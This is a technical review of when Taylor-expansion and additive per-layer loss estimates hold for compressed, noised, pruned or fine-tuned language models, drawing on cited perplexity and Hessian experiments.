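Interactions between the layers could make these predictions far too high or too low. If the Hessian has no negative curvature, as at a minimum, the true second-order rise in loss for the 2, 3 and 4 bit configuration could be anything from zero, if the layers' errors cancel completely, to (√0.12 + √0.105 + √0.10)² = 0.97, if they fully reinforce one another. If the errors are independent between layers and have zero mean, the interactions average to zero, so the average rise is the sum, 0.325.

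Measuring the coefficients with random noise can't show whether this cancellation also happens for rounding errors. When the noise is independent, its interactions average to zero, and it samples all directions in a layer equally, so it gives a sensible αₗ even if the assumption about the Hessian is false. The assumption matters when αₗ is applied to rounding errors, which are fixed and may favour some directions.

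### Tests on Llama and OPT

To test the theorem, Malinovskii and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with many different grids, from about 2 to 8 bits per weight, and compared the measured perplexity with the prediction. The two were close above 3 bits and diverged below that.

Their rounding method suits the theorem because it spreads the rounding error over many directions, much like noise. It does this by first applying a random Hadamard transform, a rotation that mixes groups of weights and makes their distribution nearly Gaussian. The transform also gives every layer almost the same t for a given grid, so in this test the prediction reduces to the original perplexity plus t² times the sum of the coefficients. The agreement is therefore evidence that the sum is right, but only weak evidence about the individual coefficients.

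Varying the bit width between layers is a better test of the coefficients. At an average of 3.25 bits, the same kind of grid gave a perplexity of 7.110 when every layer had the same width and 6.359 when the coefficients determined the widths. The loss change fell from 0.238 to 0.126 nats. Coefficients from random tokens instead of Wikipedia text gave a perplexity of 6.388, so most of the benefit didn't depend on real text.

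Malinovskii and colleagues checked the assumption about the Hessian on OPT-125M, which has 12 blocks with six weight matrices each. The Hessian of even one 768 × 768 matrix would have about 350 billion entries, so they computed exact Hessians for four small sets of weights:

| Weights included | Number |
|---|---|
| One row of the first block's query matrix | 768 |
| 300 weights from each matrix in the first block | 1,800 |
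| 150 weights from each block's query matrix | 1,800 |
| 25 weights from each of the 72 matrices | 1,800 |

In plots of all four, the diagonal stood out from the other entries, including those that link different layers. Too little text is unlikely to explain this pattern. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)*, a report on how to do these calculations, found that about 60 of the 140 available passages were enough to estimate a 25 × 25 Hessian accurately.

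Still, 1,800 weights are only 0.002% of the 85 million in these matrices, and small off-diagonal entries matter more as their number grows. Suppose every diagonal entry is 1 and every other entry is 0.0001, which would look diagonal in a plot. If 1,800 weights all move by the same amount in the same direction, the off-diagonal entries add 18% to the second-order term. If all 589,824 weights of one query matrix move this way, the off-diagonal entries contribute 59 times as much as the diagonal. Independent errors would avoid this, but the plots can't show whether rounding errors are independent. The theorem also requires the diagonal entries to be equal within each layer, and a visible diagonal doesn't show that they are.

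### One coefficient per layer

*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a survey of methods that change the weights' coordinates before rounding, describes the theorem's limits. The proof drops the Hessian blocks between layers, a step Jokar treats as an empirical claim. The proof also treats the curvature within a layer as equal in all directions, so the layer's inputs don't appear in the formula. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the input-weighted errors that GPTQ minimizes, and it doesn't cover rounding of activations.

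The inputs can greatly change the effect of a weight error. Suppose a layer has two weights and two uncorrelated inputs whose squares average 9 and 1. An error of 0.1 in the first weight causes an average squared output error of 0.09, while the same error in the second weight causes 0.01. Both errors have the same t, so the theorem predicts the same rise in perplexity.

The theorem can also rank rounding methods in the wrong order. For a fixed grid, rounding each weight to its nearest value gives the smallest possible t. GPTQ rounds some weights to values further away to reduce the output error, so its t is at least as large. The theorem would predict a higher perplexity for GPTQ than for rounding to nearest, but GPTQ's perplexity is usually lower.

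Yoshida and Ichikawa (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity*, work out how wrong a single coefficient can be. They compare it with the K-FAC estimate, which includes both the inputs and the output gradients. For any choice of coefficient, some error in the layer makes the two estimates differ by a factor of at least

√(κ(A) κ(G))

Here A and G are the two K-FAC matrices, and κ is the ratio of a matrix's largest curvature to its smallest. In the two-weight example, κ(A) is 9 and there is only one output, so the factor is 3. Using the best single coefficient is equivalent to setting both average squares to 3, which is a third of the first and three times the second.

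In Qwen3-8B, the factor ranged from about 60 in one matrix to more than 10¹³ in another. These are worst cases, which occur only when the whole error lies in the most or least sensitive direction. Ordinary rounding errors spread over many directions, so the typical distortion must be far smaller.

Errors in scoring individual layers can be large enough to spoil an allocation. Yoshida and Ichikawa tested Q-Palette, which chooses bit widths using the theorem's coefficients, with GPTQ in place of its own rounding. On Qwen3-8B at an average of 3 bits, it gave a perplexity of 12.28, compared with 9.64 when every layer used 3 bits. Allocating bits by adding up estimates that include the input and gradient sizes gave 9.41. Both allocation rules are additive, so the failure on this model came mostly from how Q-Palette scored each layer rather than from ignoring interactions between layers. Using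 GPTQ also put the coefficients outside the theorem's scope.

### When removing more does less damage

Sieberling and colleagues found a more direct failure of additivity when they removed attention layers and MLPs from Llama-3-8B. Removing one set of these parts raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.54 to 188.01. Removing the same set and some other parts gave a perplexity of 24.39, so the additional removals lowered the loss by 2.0 nats. The additional removals also lowered the perplexity on two collections of web pages, from 147.25 to 35.53 and from 70.46 to 26.24.

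A sum of positive layer errors cannot predict this, because removing another part always increases the sum. A second-order estimate that includes interactions between parts could in principle predict it, if the errors from some parts offset those from others. But deleting a whole layer is such a large change that there is little reason to expect a Taylor estimate to be accurate.

Measuring single blocks more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Sieberling and colleagues compared EvoPress, their evolutionary search that tests whole configurations, with pruning methods that score blocks. One of these, Shortened Llama, removes each block in turn, measures the perplexity, and then deletes the blocks whose removal raised it least. On Mistral-7B, Shortened Llama and the other scoring methods failed entirely once they had removed more than 31.25% of the model, while EvoPress still found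 working models with half of the layers removed. Shortened Llama directly measures the effect of removing each block on its own, so the error comes from combining those measurements.

Additive rules also did badly in a test with quantization. Sieberling and colleagues calculated each layer's output error relative to the size of its output, then chose the configuration with the smallest total at an average of 3 bits. They compared it with using 3 bits everywhere and with EvoPress:

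| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.54 | 4.82 | 4.02 |
| Smallest sum of layer errors | 29.00 | 5.79 | 5.72 |
| 3 bits everywhere | 12.19 | 5.54 | 5.18 |
| EvoPress | 7.49 | 5.21 | 5.09 |

The configuration with the smallest sum was the worst choice for all three models. However, this sum gives every layer's relative error the same weight, so the result shows that an unweighted sum is a poor guide. The linearity theorem also implies this when the layers' coefficients differ. The ranking for Llama-3-8B also depended on the measure. On a set of reasoning tasks, the configuration with the smallest sum scored 61.3%, compared with 60.2% for 3 bits everywhere.

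### Estimating the interactions

One remedy is to estimate the interactions and add them to the sum. *IMPQ* (Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2025), since renamed CoopQ, does this with Shapley values, which divide a joint result among the members of a group. The method starts with every layer at 4 bits, lowers the layers to 2 bits one at a time in random order, and records the loss change at each step. A layer's Shapley value is the average loss change from lowering that layer, taken over many orders.

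Suppose lowering the precision of layer A alone raises the loss by 0.1, lowering B alone raises it by 0.2, and lowering both raises it by 0.5. Adding the first two changes predicts only 0.3. When the layers are lowered in random order, A adds 0.1 to the loss if it goes first and 0.3 if it goes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. B's is 0.3 by the same calculation. The two values add up to the correct total, but they overestimate the effect of lowering just one layer. Measuring layers while others are already at low precision makes the coefficients better suited to heavily compressed models.

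Zhao and colleagues estimate the interactions from the covariance of the layers' loss changes across the random orders. This is questionable because, with two layers, the covariance can't show whether the errors reinforce or offset each other. In the example, the interaction is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the covariance is −0.01. If lowering both layers raised the loss by only 0.1, the interaction would be −0.2, but the covariance would still be −0.01. With more layers, the loss changes in every order still add up to the same total, so each layer's covariances with the others sum to zero or less, whatever the true interactions are.

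With GPTQ rounding on Llama-3.1-8B, the method did outperform the alternatives it was tested against. Its average perplexity was 307 between 2 and 2.5 bits, compared with 1,210 for the best alternative, and 14.57 just below 4 bits, compared with 19.05. Zhao and colleagues summarize the reductions as 20% to 80%, but on Gemma-2-9B near 4 bits a gradient-based score did better, with a perplexity of 16.79 against the method's 21.96. The alternatives were simple scores, such as the size of a layer's activations or the number of extreme weights, and did not include coefficients measured by perturbing one layer at a time.

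The interaction estimates contributed almost nothing to these gains. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average perplexity was 2,790 with the interactions at half strength, 2,810 without them and 2,830 at full strength. Most of the improvement must come from the Shapley values, which are simply added together when the interactions are left out. Calculating the Shapley values for an 8B model took about 18 hours on one GPU.

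### Searching with the measured loss

Yoshida and Ichikawa also tried including interactions directly in the calculation that chooses the bit widths. They included only interactions between matrices of the same type in neighbouring blocks, and replaced each with an estimate of its size that ignores its sign. This gave no improvement over the additive rule. One likely reason is that such estimates make every interaction look harmful, even when the errors offset each other.

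What did help was a search that starts from the additive solution. Each step considers swaps in which one matrix gains a bit and another loses one. The interaction estimates select up to 100 promising swaps, and the search then runs the model with each of them and keeps the best. It repeats this for at most 20 rounds, or until no swap lowers the measured loss. The perplexities for Llama-3-8B, which starts at 5.49, were:

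| Average bits | One coefficient per matrix | Input and gradient sizes included | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 6.06 | 5.86 | 5.85 |
| 3.50 | 7.03 | 6.30 | 6.30 |
| 3.00 | 9.16 | 7.54 | 7.15 |
| 2.75 | 11.95 | 9.69 | 8.83 |
| 2.50 | 21.43 | 13.21 | 11.86 |
| 2.25 | 47.20 | 35.75 | 22.41 |

The search lowered the loss by 0.002 nats at 4 bits, 0.05 at 3 bits and 0.47 at 2.25 bits. The better layer scores lowered it by 0.034 nats at 4 bits, but by less than the search did at 3 and 2.25 bits. Some of the search's gain may come from correcting other errors, such as the remainder of the Taylor estimate, because it accepts any swap that lowers the measured loss. But the search gained less when Yoshida and Ichikawa selected swaps using single-layer scores instead of the interaction estimates, so those estimates contained some useful information.

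The search requires running changed models up to 2,000 times, so it is no longer strictly a prediction. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement on text outside the calibration set. For Llama-2-7B at 2.25 bits, it lowered the loss on the web pages used for calibration but raised the perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.01 to 11.19.

### Size and kind of perturbation

The results for and against additivity mostly concern perturbations of different sizes. Rounding Gaussian weights gives a t² of about 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.12 at 2 bits, while removing a layer sets all of its weights to zero, so t² is 1. The linearity theorem's predictions already diverged from the measurements below 3 bits, and removing a layer is a much larger perturbation. Dan Alistarh co-wrote papers on both sides, the linearity theorem paper and *EvoPress*. Sieberling and colleagues designed the *EvoPress* search on the view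 that configurations behave roughly as an additive rule would predict, and they proved that it finds the best configuration quickly when the errors add exactly.

The experiments on Llama-3-8B at 3 bits are the closest to a direct comparison, since both papers used GPTQ with groups of 128 weights. The unweighted sum gave a perplexity of 29.00, the theorem's coefficients gave 9.16, and the additive rule with input and gradient sizes gave 7.54. EvoPress, a search that tests complete configurations, reached 7.49. The calibration data and the allowed bit widths differed, so the small gap between 7.54 and 7.49 means little. But a well-weighted additive rule came about as close to the original model as the search did, which suggests that poor weighting caused most of the increase in perplexity with the unweighted sum.

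Even when perturbations are small, whether the errors of separate layers add up depends on the kind of perturbation. Some compression methods fit each layer to the inputs it receives from the layers already rounded, so that its error partly offsets their errors. The sum of the layers' separate loss changes then overestimates the total change, and a fitted layer may no longer work well if the other layers are compressed differently. Sieberling and colleagues avoid this by compressing each layer independently before combining them, and warn that the combined model may otherwise perform worse.

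## How fast does the estimate go wrong as the perturbation grows?

Even for a single layer, a Taylor estimate has a remainder, and the remainder grows faster than the estimate itself. Suppose one weight moves by δ, and the curvature changes by at most ρ per unit of movement. After the weight has moved a distance t, the curvature differs from its original value by at most ρt. The slope is then off by at most ½ρt², and the loss by at most ρt³/6. For many weights, the same argument along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones gives

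size of the second-order estimate's remainder ≤ ρ‖δ‖³ / 6

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared movements. *BARQ* states this bound for rounded language models. An estimate that uses only the gradient has a remainder of at most ½h‖δ‖², where h is the largest curvature along the path. Doubling the perturbation therefore multiplies the first-order estimate's error by about four and the second-order estimate's error by about eight.

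When the gradient is negligible, the second-order estimate itself grows fourfold with each doubling, so its relative error doubles. For example, if a weight has a curvature of 4 that rises at a rate of 12:

| Movement | Second-order estimate | Remainder | Remainder as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.00025 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 20% |

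This pattern holds only while the cubic term dominates the remainder. If the weight moved in the opposite direction, the remainder would change sign and the estimate would be too high by the same amounts.

The bound is hard to use as a guarantee for a large model. A rounding error of 0.003 in each of 16.8 million weights gives a perturbation of length about 12.3, whose cube is about 1,860. The bound then guarantees a remainder below 0.01 nats only if ρ stays below about 0.00003 along the whole path. The true remainder may be far smaller, because the bound allows for the worst possible direction.

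The bound also assumes that the loss is a smooth function of the weights. *Few Bits, One Law* (2026) warns that this can fail when later layers do their own rounding. Suppose a later layer rounds its inputs to multiples of 0.1. An input that moves from 0.01 to 0.04 still rounds to 0, but one that moves from 0.049 to 0.051 jumps from 0 to 0.1 after rounding. Derivatives at the original weights don't reflect that jump. The bound then applies only to perturbations that leave all the later rounding unchanged, or to a smoothed version of the model.

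### Random noise

If the noise is symmetric, each perturbation is as likely as its opposite, so the cubic terms cancel in the average, just as the first-order terms do. The error of the expected loss change therefore starts at the fourth power. For one weight with curvature h, fourth derivative q and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ,

expected loss change = ½hσ² + ⅛qσ⁴ + smaller terms

When predicting the average loss change over many random draws of noise, doubling the noise quadruples the relative error. At low noise levels this error is very small, so the average is easier to predict than the result of any one draw.

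Rounding errors can be asymmetric and can have a nonzero mean. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) analyzes how the loss change scales when each extra bit halves the errors. If their mean is zero, the leading term falls fourfold per bit. Clipping large values or rounding with a bias can shift the mean, which adds a first-order term that only halves with each bit. Suppose that at 4 bits the variance contributes 0.004 nats and the shift contributes 0.001. At 8 bits, they contribute 0.000016 and 0.000063. The shift's share of the total rises from one fifth to four fifths, so the relative error of an estimate that ignores it grows as the perturbation shrinks.

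Measurements by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* let us check the σ² rule on real models. They trained two versions of GPT-2 with 127 million weights each, one in the usual way and the other with noise of σ = 0.01 in its weights at every step. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights of both. The table compares the measured rise in loss with a pure σ² rule, fitted to each model at the point where its loss had risen by 0.08 nats.

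| Noise σ | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training, measured | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.57 | 3.03 | 4.36 |
| Usual training, σ² rule | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Trained with noise, measured | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Trained with noise, σ² rule | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

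For the model with the usual training, the rule predicts half the true rise at σ = 0.020 and less than a quarter at 0.030. For the model trained with noise, the rule starts to underestimate the rise in this way at about twice as much noise. In both models, the true rise is about 0.25 nats when the rule predicts 0.18. The losses are given to only two decimal places, so each fit could be off by about an eighth, and two small models are not much evidence. Still, the pattern suggests that the predicted loss change is a better warning of a bad estimate than the size of the noise is.

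### Why more terms may not help

Adding cubic and higher terms might seem like the obvious remedy. The one-logit formula, which gives the exact loss change for a weight that acts on a single logit, shows why this can fail. Suppose a connection adds sw to the logit of a wrong token that has a probability of 0.2. Removing the connection changes the loss as follows:

| sw | Exact | First-order | Second-order |
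|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.082 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| 1 | −0.135 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| 2 | −0.190 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −0.219 | −0.80 | +0.48 |

Each doubling of sw multiplies the first-order error by about three to four and the second-order error by about six to eight, roughly as the scaling laws predict. At sw = 4, the second-order estimate predicts that removing the connection would raise the loss by 0.48 nats, when it would actually lower the loss by 0.22. However large sw is, removing the connection can't lower the loss by more than 0.223 nats, because the wrong token has only 20% of the probability. The estimates are polynomials in sw, so they can't level off at that limit as the exact curve does.

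Adding higher-order terms doesn't fix the estimate. At sw = 4, the estimates of order three to eight are −0.54, −0.48, 0.28, −0.38, −0.58 and 0.26. They fluctuate around the true value, and the fluctuations eventually grow without limit.

Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, explains this with a standard result about Taylor series. A series converges only up to the distance of the nearest point where the function breaks down, and that point may be a complex number. The exact loss change here is the logarithm of 0.8 + 0.2e^(−sw), which breaks down where that sum is zero. No real value of sw makes it zero, but sw = −ln 4 + iπ does, because e^(−iπ) is −1. The distance from zero to that point is

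√(ln²4 + π²) ≈ 3.43

so the series converges when sw is between −3.43 and 3.43, and diverges outside that range. For a token of probability p, the 4 becomes (1 − p)/p. The limit is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is π, and rises to about 7.6 at p = 0.001. Sao derives the formula for two classes. It applies here because the other tokens' logits all stay fixed, so those tokens act as a single class.

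When the series converges, enough terms will give an accurate answer, but two may be too few. In the example, the second-order estimate has the wrong sign for any sw above 2.5, which is well inside the convergence limit.

When a perturbation moves many logits, the limit has no simple formula, but Sao proves a lower bound on it. If the logits change in proportion to the perturbation, the series converges at any position in the text where the largest and smallest logit changes differ by less than π. A perturbation that raises one logit by 2 and lowers another by 1 passes this test, but one twice as large fails it. The guarantee covers the average loss over a long text only if every position passes. The calculation takes about one and a half times as much compute as running the original model. The bound is probably too cautious for language models, since a very unlikely token can have a large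 logit change with little effect on the loss.

Sao tested the bound on six small networks by taking one training step of varying size. None of them lost accuracy when the step was within the bound, and they began to lose accuracy at one to ten times the bound. These tests support the theory only indirectly, because they measured the damage from each step and not the error of a Taylor estimate.

If softmax is the main source of error, one can compute it exactly and use a linear approximation only for the logits. In the one-logit example, this gives the exact change in loss for a perturbation of any size. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that in experiments on training steps, this hybrid generally stayed accurate for longer than a quadratic approximation. The hybrid can't correct errors in the logits, which come from the layers below.

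### Longer training and larger errors

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared the true loss with an estimate based on a computed Hessian. They used three models with 30 million weights each, trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. For each model, they drew one random perturbation, scaled it to many sizes, and measured the loss at each. They then did the same along the line from the original model to a version fine-tuned on news articles.

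In both the random and the fine-tuning directions, the estimate was close to the true loss near the original weights, but the true loss was substantially higher than the estimate for larger perturbations. The agreement near zero shows that the Hessian was right, so the error for larger perturbations must come from the remainder.

The amount of training also mattered. Springer and colleagues trained models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added noise of the same size to each model's weights. The noise raised perplexity more in models trained on more tokens. Those models also started from a lower perplexity, so the difference is even larger when measured as a change in loss. With enough noise, the models trained on more tokens had a higher perplexity than some trained on fewer.

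Rising curvature during training could explain this for small perturbations. Springer and colleagues argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because for larger perturbations the loss rises well above what the curvature predicts. Anyone who measures the curvature and the safe noise level at one stage of training should therefore measure both again at later stages.

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend in a GPT-2 experiment, where the region of low loss around the weights widened during training. The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Chen and colleagues trained for eight times the commonly recommended length, or about 160 tokens per weight if the recommendation is 20. Springer and colleagues trained their 30-million-weight models for about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight, so most of them trained for far longer. They also lowered the learning rate to zero before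 each measurement, while Chen and colleagues compared different points in one training run.

### Flat regions with steep walls

In larger models, Chen and colleagues found what they call basins, regions where random noise hardly affects the model's performance but beyond which it collapses. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on several benchmarks, including a set of programming problems:

| Noise σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
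|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of programming problems solved | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

The score has dropped by 0.08 at σ = 0.003, so a σ² rule fitted there would predict a drop of 0.32 at σ = 0.006. The actual drop is 0.88, which is the whole score. Larger models had wider basins. The basin around Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as the one around the 7B model, and the 0.5B model had no clear basin.

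Chen and colleagues found these basins in right-or-wrong scores, but the likelihood of the text changed smoothly with the noise. Part of the difference is a threshold effect. If noise lowers the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss at that position rises by 0.41 nats, but the model still picks the same token. Chen and colleagues think this isn't the full explanation, because inside a basin the model often worded its answer differently and still got it right. Either way, an accurate estimate of the loss change can't show how close a benchmark score is to collapse.

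The GPT-2 figures suggest that the loss can have a milder version of the same shape. Suppose that moving a distance t in some direction changes the loss by 0.01t² + 0.5t¹⁰. At t = 0.5, the true change is 0.0030 and the second-order estimate is 0.0025, which is close enough for most purposes. At t = 1, the true change is 0.51 but the estimate is only 0.01. The tenth-order term causes this steep rise but has almost no effect near t = 0, so measuring the slope and curvature there more accurately would not reveal it.

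Kim and Kratsios prove that the loss, slope and curvature at the original weights may not be enough to choose which blocks to store at higher precision. They construct blocks that match on all three but suffer different damage at the size of the actual rounding error. A rule that uses only those quantities can't distinguish the blocks, so it may keep the wrong ones at higher precision. The resulting damage can exceed that of the best choice by any amount, even though the blocks' errors add exactly.

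The distance to the wall also depends on the direction of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful perturbation of Qwen2.5-7B and other models, and found that even the smallest one they tested destroyed all the abilities they measured. Random noise rarely comes near such a direction, because in a model with billions of weights it spreads almost evenly over all directions. Fine-tuning doesn't spread out in this way. For the GPT-2 model with the usual training, noise of σ = 0.010 raised the loss by 0.08 nats, while fine-tuning on a collection of web pages moved the weights a hundredth as far and raised the loss on the original kind of text by 1.85 nats. A safe distance measured with random noise is therefore a poor guide to the safe distance for structured perturbations.

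### Measuring at the full size

One solution is to perturb the model by the full amount and measure the result. Kim and Kratsios tested how much the size of the perturbation matters. They rounded one block at a time to 4 bits and recorded the resulting error in the residual stream. They then added that error to the original model's residual stream, at full size or scaled down, and measured the change in loss on a calibration text. Finally, they compared the ranking of the blocks with the measured damage from 4-bit rounding on 131,072 other tokens. The average Spearman correlations were:

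| Share of the rounding error | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Three models held back for testing | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

By comparison, HAWQ-V2, the better of Kim and Kratsios's two Hessian scores, averaged 0.70 on the first group and 0.22 on the second. It multiplies a block's average curvature by its squared rounding error.

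The full-size measurement is clearly the best predictor, but the remainder may not be the main reason. If the loss change were purely second-order, it would quadruple when the error doubled. Going from half-size to full-size error multiplied the median block's loss change by about four in most models, with a range of 3.0 to 4.6 across models. A quadratic therefore seems to work reasonably well for a typical block at the error size produced by 4-bit rounding.

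A nonzero gradient could explain why the small perturbations did worse, since the first-order term matters more as a perturbation shrinks. At one sixteenth of the full size, the slope on the calibration text has 16 times as much influence on the ranking as it does at full size, and it may not carry over to other text. The Hessian scores have a different weakness, because they average the curvature over all directions in a block's weights, while rounding moves the weights in one direction. Kim and Kratsios note that the comparison also mixes two kinds of perturbation, since the Hessian scores concern the weights and the small perturbations act on the residual stream. A second-order estimate along each block's actual rounding error would be a fairer test of the Taylor expansion.

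The full-size measurements led to better choices of which blocks to keep at 8 bits. Kim and Kratsios tested seven models that they had not used to develop the method, keeping a quarter or half of the blocks at 8 bits and rounding the rest to 4. Choosing the 8-bit blocks by measured damage gave a lower perplexity than HAWQ-V2 in all 14 cases. With a quarter of the blocks at 8 bits, perplexity was 11.40 instead of HAWQ-V2's 12.01 on OLMo-2-7B, a loss difference of 0.05 nats, but only 7.10 instead of 7.13 on Qwen2.5-14B. HAWQ-V2 did better at that budget on Pythia-6.9B, one of the models used during development.

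The gap was much larger when only a few blocks could stay at high precision. With simple rounding and two blocks of Mistral-NeMo at 8 bits, choosing the blocks with HAWQ-V2 gave a perplexity of 16.6, hardly better than the 17.0 with every block at 4 bits. A greedy search that re-ran the model for every possible upgrade reached 8.3, partly because it could account for interactions between blocks.

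Full-size measurements reduce the compute that prediction saves, because each block needs a separate run of a changed model. Measuring 224 matrices at three bit widths takes 672 runs, and a new rounding method requires repeating them all. For one rounding of one block, a full-size measurement saves no compute, because it is the same as testing the changed model.

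## Do the estimates hold for training steps and model edits?

Rounding and hardware noise change a model's weights in directions that don't depend on the loss. A training step or an edit usually follows a gradient, which makes the first-order term as large as possible for a change of that length. A step of length η straight down a gradient of length ‖g‖ has a first-order term of −η‖g‖. A random perturbation of the same length is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and in a model with n weights its first-order term is typically about η‖g‖/√n. With eight billion weights, that is about 90,000 times smaller.

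The first-order term also averages to zero under symmetric noise, even where the gradient is not zero, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out for a rounded model. An edit is a single perturbation in a chosen direction, so its first-order term does not average out.

These updates often have low rank as well. At one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is baᵀ, where a is the layer's input and b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A step of size η changes the matrix by −ηbaᵀ, which has rank one. For another token with input a′, this shifts the layer's output by −η(a·a′)b. The shift is zero if the two inputs are orthogonal, and large if they have large norms and point in similar directions. The trace formula averages the curvature over all directions, so it predicts the effect of such a change poorly.

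An edit also involves two losses, one on the text it should change and one on everything else. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the first-order term of the Taylor estimate to represent the gain on the new task and the second-order term to represent the damage to existing abilities. This leaves out the slope of the loss on the old material. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) justifies the omission by assuming that pretraining ended near a minimum. It then replaces the Hessian with the Fisher matrix and adds up each layer's contribution separately, so its estimate of forgetting depends on three approximations.

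### A linearity test on Qwen3-4B

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, tested how long a step can be before a first-order prediction fails. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 100 factual statements with the answer missing. For each one, they computed the gradient of the target answer's logit with respect to the weights of layer 10, and moved those weights a distance η along it. The first-order prediction is that the logit rises by η‖g‖. They compared the actual changes with the predictions by fitting a line across the 100 statements:

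| Step size η | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

At a step of 0.01, the predictions were somewhat too large but still nearly proportional to the actual changes, while at 0.1 they were almost useless.

The step size here is the total distance the weights move. A rounding error of 0.003 per weight moves a single 4096 × 4096 matrix over 100 times as far as the step at which the linear prediction failed. A model can still work after this rounding because so little of the error lies along any one sensitive direction.

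The test predicts only the target logit. Because the loss depends on all the logits, predicting that one accurately is not enough to predict the change in loss.

Gradients can also predict an edit's side effects. Chang and colleagues took 410 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", and computed the gradient of the same answer's log-probability after each. An edit that makes "Paris" more likely after the first prompt should make it less likely after the second, so the two gradients should have a cosine similarity near −1. The average similarity was 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in a 30-billion-weight version and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B. If the two gradients are equally long, a small gradient step that raises the log-probability of "Paris" by 0.1 after the plain prompt would also raise it by 0.085 after the negated one in Qwen3-4B. These gradients covered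 only the last block and the unembedding matrix, so an edit to layer 10 might behave differently.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning takes many steps, but the total change in the weights can still be small enough for a first-order estimate. *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) used gradients to estimate a model's loss after fine-tuning on different subsets of data. On five models, the estimates came within 1% of the true final loss. The error could be a much larger share of the loss change. If the final loss were 2 nats, an error of 1% would be 0.02 nats, which may exceed the difference between two subsets. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) also reports negligible first-order errors in models with 7 to 34 billion weights.

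Those results concern the task the model is learning. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead examined the loss on the original pretraining text, computing the quadratic estimate for the actual weight change from each of many fine-tuning runs on code. The estimate was usually too high. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates and became less accurate as the learning rate or the amount of pretraining increased. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned on news articles, the true loss was well above the estimate. So the remainder can have either sign, and the quadratic estimate is not a safe upper limit on forgetting.

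### Predicting a loss or a training path

Once the weight change is known, predicting its effect on the loss takes one calculation. Predicting where training will move the weights is harder, because an error in one step's slope changes the starting point of every later step. For example, suppose gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.49 trains a single weight, and the loss has a curvature of 4. Each step multiplies the weight's offset from the minimum by 1 − 0.49 × 4 = −0.96, so after 50 steps the distance has shrunk to 13% of its starting value. If the curvature is 4.2, the multiplier is −1.058, and after 50 steps the distance has grown seventeenfold. For a fixed movement away from the minimum, the same difference in curvature changes the loss increase by only 5%.

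To test the estimates over stretches of training, Meterez and colleagues trained a transformer with 150 million weights, not counting its embedding and unembedding matrices, on 3 billion tokens and saved a copy after every 10% of training. They then trained each copy for another 10% of the token budget, using an approximation of the loss built around that copy's weights. One approximation made the logits linear in the weights and kept softmax exact. The other was quadratic in the weights, with the Gauss–Newton matrix as its curvature. They changed nothing else about the training.

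They then measured the true loss at the weights this training reached, and recorded how long the drop in loss stayed within 10% of the drop in the real run. With 64 passages per training step, the results, as percentages of the whole training run, were:

| Starting point | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear logits, exact softmax | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
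| Quadratic loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |

Each continuation lasted 10%, so the highest possible score was 10%. The quadratic approximation failed almost immediately early in training, but near the end it held for about 250 million tokens, or about 3,800 steps.

The approximations probably succeeded late in training partly because the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak over the run, so later steps moved the weights less. With a constant learning rate, they followed real training very poorly. The score also compares true losses at two sets of weights, so it doesn't test whether the quadratic formula gives the right loss at either.

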